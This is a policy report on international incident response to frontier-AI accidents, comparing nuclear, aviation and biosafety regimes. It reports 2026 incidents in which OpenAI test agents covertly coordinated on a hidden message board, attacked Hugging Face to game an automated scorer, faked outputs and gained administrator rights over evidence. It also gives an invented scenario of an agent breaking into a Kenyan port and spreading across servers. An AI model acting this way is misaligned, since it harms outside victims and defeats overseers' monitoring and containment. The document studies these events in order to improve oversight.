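Plans for cyberattacks already divide the work. In a draft national plan, CISA (2025) sets out four lines of effort: asset response (helping the victim repair its systems), threat response (pursuing the attacker), intelligence support (gathering information on the threat) and affected entity response (the victim managing its own affairs). The developer of a runaway agent does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it is neither the victim nor quite the attacker, yet it may be the only party able to stop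 the attack.

The United States has not settled what role developers should play. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need clarifying. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established incident-response firms. OpenAI did hire one after the Hugging Face breach. The research groups seem better suited to explaining an agent's behaviour than to repairing a victim's network, so a serious incident would need both kinds of help.

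### Ortega's three phases

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a mandatory regime for the United States in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The regime has three phases, which cover preparation, rapid response and "hardening defences".

The first two phases depend on the "national security case" that a developer writes before release and on its 24-hour report to a government agency. In the case, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. If such a person then used the model to break into a water company, the claim would look weaker and the developer would have to report the event.

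The agency would have its strongest powers in the last phase. It could question the model extensively, examine some of its inner workings, and read the developer's documents and test results. It could then require improvements from every developer with the same weakness, including those that had no incident. This would matter because several companies suffered similar escapes in the summer of 2026.

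Ortega bases the design on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Like frontier AI, all three could cause thousands of deaths within months in the worst case. That is a good argument for strict rules, but it does not show that the same response would work for AI. Ortega also gives one agency tasks that aviation divides between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the rules. An agency that does both may be reluctant to find that its own rules contributed to an accident.

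The regime covers models after public release, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar safety arguments for internal use.

### The ten American practices

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA starts earlier in a model's life, with training and testing. Its ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Prepare staff and the organisation |
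| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public |

The technical controls seem to reflect lessons from the summer's incidents. Each agent should have access only to what its task requires and should reach only network addresses on an approved list. Where possible, companies should dedicate each computer to a single job and prevent agents from communicating outside intended channels. OpenAI's agents had passed messages through a shared internal server. The agencies also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit flaws frequently, which is more realistic than the assumption behind many of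 the tests that went wrong.

To prepare for a halt, a company should write down its response to defined scenarios, automate that response where possible, and run drills. Drills matter because an automatic shutdown can fail when staff need it, as OpenAI's did in September. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

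Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint has some merit, because a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network cannot use a developer's reporting channel until it knows who the developer is. The hospital may also lack a plan of its own. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that many organisations have tested plans for ordinary cyberattacks, but few have updated them for AI incidents.

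A public inbox for reports about agents of unknown origin would fill part of this gap, and the accident-response body could run one for countries that don't have their own.

### China's four phases

China applies its general emergency system to AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which a national standards committee applied to generative AI services in guidelines issued in September 2025:

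- Prevention and preparedness: Providers invest in emergency plans and staff before anything goes wrong.
- Monitoring and early warning: They watch their services continuously, with automated checks on what goes into a model and what comes out.
- Response and rescue: They act quickly to deal with an emergency they have identified.
- Recovery and reconstruction: They assess their own response afterwards.

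The wider system's main advantage is that it already defines responsibilities and can mobilise resources quickly. Regulators should also know whom to contact, because providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

Zhang and colleagues still think the arrangements are underdeveloped for a catastrophe, since current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They would require developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, what results would cause concern and which safeguards would follow. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already does something like this, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. Such policies belong to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues say they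 are more interested in prevention than in emergency response, so their proposal adds little to response and rescue.

China's guidelines and Ortega's regime both focus on models that the public can use. However, escapes during testing caused most of the worst incidents of 2026. Of the three designs, only the American guidance is written for such escapes, and compliance with it is voluntary. None of them settles how one country would help another.

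### Ready-made tools inside existing bodies

Chatham House proposes to fill that gap by preparing tools that existing organisations can use at once. Each can adopt a protocol for its own work without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has arrangements for crises and could extend them to a market shock caused by AI. Other bodies could agree on "red lines" that activate a protocol when someone crosses them. For example, the use of AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to report it.

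Treaties that governments draft in advance need more work. Chatham House argues that states should settle the scope, main obligations and means of enforcement early, but build the text from separate modules so that they can adapt it to the crisis that occurs. They could leave the hardest disputes, such as who bears the costs, until they bring the agreement into force. That would make drafting easier, but states would then face those disputes during an emergency, when terms agreed in advance, like the Assistance Convention's on costs and liability, would be most useful.

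Chatham House distinguishes circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce a certain kind of dangerous output, from kill switches, which shut the model down or pause its use. It wants companies to agree with governments on when to use them. It also proposes cross-border teams of specialists to diagnose the problem and help contain it.

This approach is probably the quickest way to get a basic service running. A financial regulator understands banks better than a new AI agency would. But an AI agent can damage a bank, a hospital and a port on the same day, and the three organisations responding, each with its own protocol, would still need someone to combine their reports.

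### An invented accident, hour by hour

Suppose an American freight company uses an AI agent, built on a US developer's frontier model, to reduce delays at the port of Mombasa in Kenya. The agent finds a password in an old email, enters the port's booking system and moves the company's containers to the front of the queue. It also rents a server in the Netherlands and installs a program there that keeps making these changes, using a small open-weight model to get around obstacles.

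*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal published to invite criticism, divides the response into four periods. In the first six hours, the developer should secure its logs, record which model was running and pause access where possible, before it settles on an explanation. In the Mombasa case, the developer's monitor raises an alert in hour 2. Staff cannot show that the alert is false, so half an hour later they suspend the agent under the company's terms of service. At the port, cranes are fetching the wrong containers, and managers think they have a software fault. The developer's logs show that the agent entered a Kenyan system, but no binding AI reporting rule requires the developer to call the port.

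Between hours 6 and 24, the bookings keep changing even though the agent has stopped. The port calls Kenya's computer emergency team, which traces the changes to the Dutch server and asks its Dutch counterpart for help. The Dutch team passes the request to the hosting company, which must decide whether to close the account immediately or first take an hour to copy the evidence. Kenya is suffering the damage, the Netherlands has jurisdiction over the server, and the American developer is best placed to understand the program. None of them has authority over the whole response. Xiyue wants an independent evaluator to check the developer's account of the incident at this stage, but nobody is responsible for appointing one or has the power to give it access in all three countries.

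The hosting company copies the evidence and closes the account in hour 26. By then the program has spread to servers in two other countries and is trying passwords at a port in eastern China. The developer recognises its agent's work in the copied files and voluntarily tells CISA. For hours 24 to 48, Xiyue's principle is that experts diagnose and officials decide, but it is unclear which officials in Washington would decide whether to warn China. The State Department, the White House task force and CISA could each claim the decision. A message from the US emergency team to China's would be quickest, though the US team might have to admit that an American agent was responsible.

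By hour 48 the Chinese port has received a warning and changed its passwords. One of the two remaining hosting companies has closed its customer's account, and the other has not answered. From this point, Xiyue treats public communication as part of containment. People should learn whether access to the model has been paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Technical details that would help an imitator should go only to those who need them. The developer and the Kenyan government can each publish their own version, since neither controls the other.

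Ships are now waiting at Mombasa, and the port needs engineers to rebuild its records. Kenya can hire a security firm or ask for help from a friendly government or the developer, whose lawyers may worry that offering help looks like accepting blame. If foreign engineers come, the parties still have to agree on who directs them, who pays and who is liable if they delete the wrong files.

An accident-response body would have been most useful in hour 2. The developer could have called one number without knowing anyone in Mombasa, and the port could have blocked the stolen password before the program did most of its damage. Xiyue's timetable would have delayed contact with foreign governments until the second day at the earliest. That is reasonable for an exploit still inside a laboratory but much too late for an agent already in another country's port. The body could also have found engineers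 for Kenya under terms agreed beforehand, but it would have had no power over the hosting company that did not answer.

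## How incidents are investigated and learned from

The two 1986 nuclear conventions leave the investigation of an accident to the country concerned. Its government must pass on the cause if it knows it, but neither convention requires anyone to find it. Plant operators and regulators built most of the arrangements for learning from accidents themselves, and much of what they learn stays secret. In civil aviation, an independent state body investigates and normally publishes its findings. AI has no settled method for investigating incidents. The most detailed outside investigation so far, METR's study of the Hugging Face breach, took place because OpenAI allowed it.

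### How nuclear operators learn from one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could be much worse. The warning never reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

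American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly so that such a warning would reach every plant. INPO analyses events across the industry and tells its members which ones need action. About every two years it also sends each plant a review team that includes staff borrowed from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching control-room shifts and maintenance crews, interviewing people and comparing the plant with the best in the industry. The plant's chief executive then receives a private report and a grade.

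After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Its members now run nearly all the world's commercial nuclear power plants. WANO's peer reviews work much like INPO's and were voluntary at first. After Fukushima, the members agreed to have each plant reviewed about every four years and added emergency preparedness to the reviews.

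Regulators have a separate channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency run together. A coordinator in each country selects events that hold lessons for others and reports what happened, why, and what the plant changed. Only approved users can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish a summary every few years. The reports can take months to write, so the system complements the IAEA's emergency website but could not replace it.

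Operators accept peer review largely because an accident at one plant can close the others. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies the same image to AI companies and argues that they could copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation. American operators also have more immediate reasons to cooperate. INPO shares the grades among their chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

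Peer pressure among nuclear operators has worked best when a regulator backed it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the plant's owner, and the owner's top executives soon left.

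AI developers would probably find peer review harder to accept than nuclear companies did. Most American nuclear companies were regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little business by showing neighbouring companies their mistakes. A reviewer from a rival AI developer might see an unreleased model or a new training method.

The secrecy also stops people outside the industry from reading a plant's INPO or WANO review, even if they live nearby. They therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers missed a danger or the managers ignored a warning. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught over several years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a related argument about AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), contending that nobody can develop safety standards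 while relying on opaque judgement.

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found few details on how companies use the agreement. Such an agreement might have got the 1977 warning to Three Mile Island, but it does not include inspections of how developers run their tests.

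### Separating causes from blame in aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets out the rules for investigating air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. The country where an aircraft crashes must open an investigation, run by a body independent of its aviation regulator. The countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture can each appoint a representative, who may bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

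Under Annex 13, the investigation exists only to prevent further accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts and prosecutors can still pursue blame in separate proceedings. Investigators normally keep witness statements and cockpit voice recordings out of those proceedings, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to future investigations. In a US claim for damages, a victim's lawyers can use the facts the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collects as evidence, but not its conclusions.

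This arrangement works well when a product made in one country fails in another. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Indonesia led the investigation and American investigators took part, with Boeing as an adviser. A preliminary report a month later described how the aircraft's automatic controls had repeatedly pushed its nose down. But investigators can just recommend a fix, and only a regulator can ground an aircraft. Airlines kept flying the model, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

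Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach. The United States would have been entitled to take part, with OpenAI as its adviser, and would have had to hand over any relevant information it held. Instead, Services Australia had to ask OpenAI for details.

The main official US inquiry into the Hugging Face breach does not separate causes from blame in this way. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He also wants AI developers to face product-liability standards, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A legislature is entitled to ask both what happened and who should pay, but OpenAI's lawyers will vet every answer for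 its effect on the company's liability.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI at first gave them two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

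The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had secretly set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each of one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added a broader set using a simple search for agents that had used the board. To see what was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

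Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing from OpenAI. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one analysis agent did not make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with a harmless description. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

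Even so, they established a good deal that outsiders had not known:

- Scale: About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, including the 700 or so that joined the attack.
- Cause: The designers of the hacking test estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the board.
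- Motive: Within hours the agents could produce the codes that counted as correct answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.
- Concealment: At least 96 transcripts contained faked outputs, all of them apparently small trials of the technique.

These findings are more useful to other developers than the simpler story of agents stealing test answers, because developers can act on them by removing impossible tasks and closing off shared software. They also complicate the debate over California's deception clause. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; their tampering was mostly aimed at the scorer.

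The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour that OpenAI and METR had agreed on. It did not examine how that behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's network after 13 July. The investigators could not question the experimental model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had already shut it down.

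Most of this depended on OpenAI's permission. The company set the dates, supplied the records and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed METR to publish thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

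The public has to rely mainly on the company for everything outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR's 91-page report concentrates on the days around the attack, while OpenAI's 37-page report covers the period before it and the aftermath. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

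Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought the investigating team was far too small and refused to call its work independent. One wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access", required by law if necessary. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. The critics are right about the terms of the investigation, but the investigators disclosed them in detail, and a narrow outside investigation was much better than none.

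A footnote in METR's report is more worrying than the redactions. In it, the investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether companies would invite them back.

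METR's access to Anthropic has varied just as much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The public may still see little of what METR learns. In the first weeks of this access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors.

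Who investigates also matters. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A public body would also face political suspicion, but it would at least answer to a legislature.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. Its September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. The table lists each one with the gap it would address and an example from the year's incidents.

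| Recommendation | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require reports of near misses | Most reporting laws wait for harm | Agents took over an OpenAI server days before they reached Hugging Face |
| 2. Include training, testing and internal use | Some laws may cover only models on the market | The Hugging Face agents were taking a test |
| 3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The EU regime does not require an outside investigation | METR needed OpenAI's permission |
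| 4. Make it easier to tell whose agent is responsible | A victim may see an intruder without knowing its developer | Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI identified itself |
| 5. Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators depend on whatever records survive | METR's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and many had small gaps |
| 6. Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A company's report can help its opponents in court | OpenAI delayed its warning about Medicare, though it gave a different reason |
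| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely | Several developers had trouble with the same outside tester |

The fifth recommendation is probably the easiest to adopt, and the third depends on it, because a compulsory investigation would achieve little if the developer had already deleted the logs. The agents can also damage the evidence. By 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, so METR could not rule out that the agents had altered it. Developers need to store such records where agents cannot reach them. US standards are still at an early stage, and NIST lists evidence collection among the subjects for future work.

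The third recommendation would change the most. Carrying it out would require a body with technical staff and a right to see confidential systems, and no country has set one up for frontier AI.

### Whether compulsion would make companies less candid

A company that invites investigators in can tell its staff to speak freely. If the investigators have legal powers, the company may send lawyers to every interview and put less in writing. It may also search its old records less carefully, and developers found many of the incidents of 2026 by searching their own old records.

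The nuclear industry has made a similar argument in court. INPO gave the NRC its analyses of plant events on condition that the NRC kept them secret. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, partly because disclosure could discourage companies from volunteering information. That dispute was about publication, however, and the NRC also stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, with a legal right to go almost anywhere. INPO's peer reviews have continued alongside these inspectors for decades, so compulsory inspection evidently did not end them, though their secrecy makes it hard to judge how candid they are.

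Aviation provides better evidence. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, yet pilots, controllers and others also send around 100,000 voluntary reports a year to NASA's confidential system. NASA cannot punish them, which probably helps. Wei and Heim, who studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treat whether reports go to a regulator or another agency as an important design choice.

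In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, while promising them confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. The duty and the protection began together, so their effects cannot be separated, but the increase shows that a legal duty is compatible with much more candour.

Fear of punishment seems to do more damage. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, French prosecutors ran a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation, and British investigators complained that the judicial authorities restricted their access to the wreckage. The objection is therefore strong against an investigation that also collects evidence for a penalty, but fairly weak against one modelled on Annex 13.

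AI investigators would also depend less on people being candid for part of their work, because an agent's transcript can show what the agent did and often something of why, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. But the transcript cannot show why OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that the test could continue. Only the staff can explain that, and they are more likely to do so if their statements cannot be used in court.

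The case for compulsion is strongest when an agent has affected people outside the developer, because the victims need an account that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. GovAI would extend compulsion to sufficiently serious near misses. This is harder because often only the developer knows that a near miss has happened. Confidential peer review like INPO's may reveal more of them.

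## What the governance of synthetic biology adds

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms, or parts of them, with new or altered genes. Researchers write a DNA sequence on a computer, have a machine build it, and then put it into a cell or virus, usually to develop medicines, vaccines or crops.

Synthetic biology is a natural second analogy for AI accidents because its products can copy themselves. A microbe that escapes from a laboratory can multiply, much as an AI agent can install programs on one server after another. The tools are also cheap and widely available. A Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it ordered by mail for about $100,000, and published the work in 2018. Like a model with open weights, such a method can't be withdrawn once it is public.

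### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In 1974, soon after biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few would have to wait.

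The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. Scientists had largely respected the pause, but this was unusually easy because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories relied on public grants, and there were hardly any products to sell.

The NIH Guidelines also require institutions to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days (NIH, 2026). The deadline is shorter for some exposures, depending on the laboratory's biosafety level, which runs from 1 for harmless organisms to 4 for the most dangerous. Institutions must immediately report a clear exposure at Level 2, and even a possible exposure at Levels 3 and 4.

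In August 2026 NIH proposed a broader policy to replace the Guidelines. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. At Levels 3 and 4, it would also have to report equipment failures that could have caused a release, even if the backup systems worked. A similar rule for AI would have covered the server takeover by OpenAI's agents in early July, which happened before they reached anyone outside the company.

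The draft would require institutions to post all their incident reports online, including reports of minor incidents that need not go to NIH. It would also create a data centre to collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses and procedural problems and remove identifying details. NIH could not use these reports to penalise anyone unless an organism had escaped or someone had been infected. Whether laboratories would use this safe harbour is unknown, since NIH was still taking comments on the draft until 19 October.

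NIH can enforce these duties only through its funding. Its current rules cover all research with recombinant or synthetic DNA at any organisation that receives NIH support for such work, including projects NIH does not fund, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. The draft would extend the rules to biomedical research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money. Private companies that receive no NIH money would only be encouraged to comply. Outside a programme for listed dangerous agents, the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

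Copying this arrangement for AI would leave a large gap, because frontier developers rely mainly on private money. Conditions in government contracts might reach more of them, but a developer could still decline the contracts.

### Accidents that go unreported

Even a clear reporting duty depends on the institution recognising that it applies. In December 2019, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an air hose came off the respirator of a trainee working with a modified bird flu virus. The journalist Alison Young reported in 2023 that the university did not tell NIH for about two months, although the Guidelines require immediate notice of possible exposures at that lab's biosafety level. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

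The number of laboratory accidents that go unreported is hard to estimate. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people worldwide who had caught infections in laboratories, and 16 escapes of pathogens. American laboratories in the programme for listed agents report around 200 releases a year. Most of those releases stay inside the building and infect nobody, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the difference suggests that a count based on what institutions choose to publish will miss a great deal, which is a reason to be wary of counting AI incidents from developers' announcements.

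Governments have concealed laboratory accidents too. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

### The duty to warn about escaped organisms

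The nearest biological equivalent of the nuclear warning duty is Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003. It applies to living modified organisms, which have a new combination of genes made by modern biotechnology, so it does not cover an ordinary virus that escapes from a laboratory. The table compares the text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* with the Early Notification Convention.

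| Clause | Nuclear accidents | Modified organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release has happened or is likely, and may cross a border | A release has happened and may lead to movement across a border |
| Seriousness | The release "could" matter for another state's radiological safety | "Likely" to have significant adverse effects on biological diversity, also taking account of human health |
| Duty | The state must notify | The state must take "appropriate measures" to notify |
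| Timing | "Forthwith" | As soon as the state knows |
| Recipients | Affected countries and the IAEA | Affected countries, an online Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, international organisations |
| Details | Cause, size and likely course of the release, weather, measurements, protective measures | Quantity and traits of the organism, date and circumstances, its use, possible harm, ways to manage the risk |
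| Point of contact | Available at any hour | Named in advance, with no hours specified |
| Next step | Answer requests for more information | "Immediately consult" affected countries so that they can act |

Article 17 is weaker in most respects. It applies only once an organism has escaped and the country judges that serious harm is likely, which is much harder than judging that it is possible. For a new organism, it may take years to know. A similar test for AI would have excluded nearly all the incidents of 2026, because they did modest damage.

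The duty to consult is stronger than its nuclear counterpart, and an AI agreement should probably copy it. After the Medicare breach, Services Australia had to ask OpenAI for details. A duty to consult would have required the American side to start that conversation.

There is little evidence that countries have used Article 17 often. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *What has been done on Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures* describes plans to develop tools and guidance for responding to releases. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)*, the treaty's members invited governments to submit actual cases and information on their alert systems in 2014, eleven years after the treaty took effect. The need for this request suggests that the warning system was not used much. Many releases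 may also be too harmless to meet the threshold.

Genetically modified orange petunias were probably a harmless release, but they spread through ordinary trade until an outsider happened to recognise them. A Finnish plant scientist noticed some in Helsinki in 2015 and suspected that they were genetically modified, because petunias do not naturally produce that colour. Tests confirmed it, and in 2017 regulators in Europe and the United States found that growers had been selling such plants for years without knowing they were modified.

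Incomplete membership also weakens the protocol. More than 170 countries have joined, but the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina have not, although all four grow modified crops commercially.

Article 17 also provides no response team. If an engineered virus infected people, WHO could help, as it has after laboratory accidents. In 2004, two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS at work, and the infection spread to seven other people. One person died, and WHO helped China investigate. The UN Secretary-General can also send investigators when a state alleges a biological attack. But no international body has the specific job of tracing an engineered organism and removing it from the environment. National systems have gaps too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system structurally incapable of detecting and responding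 to certain kinds of threat.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biology also has a control that works before an accident, when a design is made into DNA. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, which can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding under an executive order. Another order cancelled that condition in 2025.

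On 5 November 2026 the White House brought the condition back in a stricter form. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers once the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Those suppliers must do the following:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA;
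- verify their customers;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

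王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") that scientists quoted by *Science* see progress but also obvious ways around the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could buy many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use and does not stop people from altering DNA by other means. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST, which must write the standards and test the screening software, will receive enough money.

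The policy shares the main limit of the NIH Guidelines, because it does not bind privately funded laboratories. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Such a law would regulate DNA suppliers but not the AI companies' own models, so it was easy for them to support. They also have reason to worry, since NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening would miss.

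The European Commission describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. Its proposed Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* explains that the Parliament and the Council decide on the proposal jointly. Ministers agreed their position on an accompanying directive in June, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026).

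American rules may affect suppliers abroad before any treaty does. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. A supplier with no American customers would have less reason to do so. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. An attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't do both, so Monrad and colleagues also want it to be hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

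The nearest AI counterpart to a DNA supplier is a company that rents out computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that such companies verify who their largest AI customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training certain powerful models.

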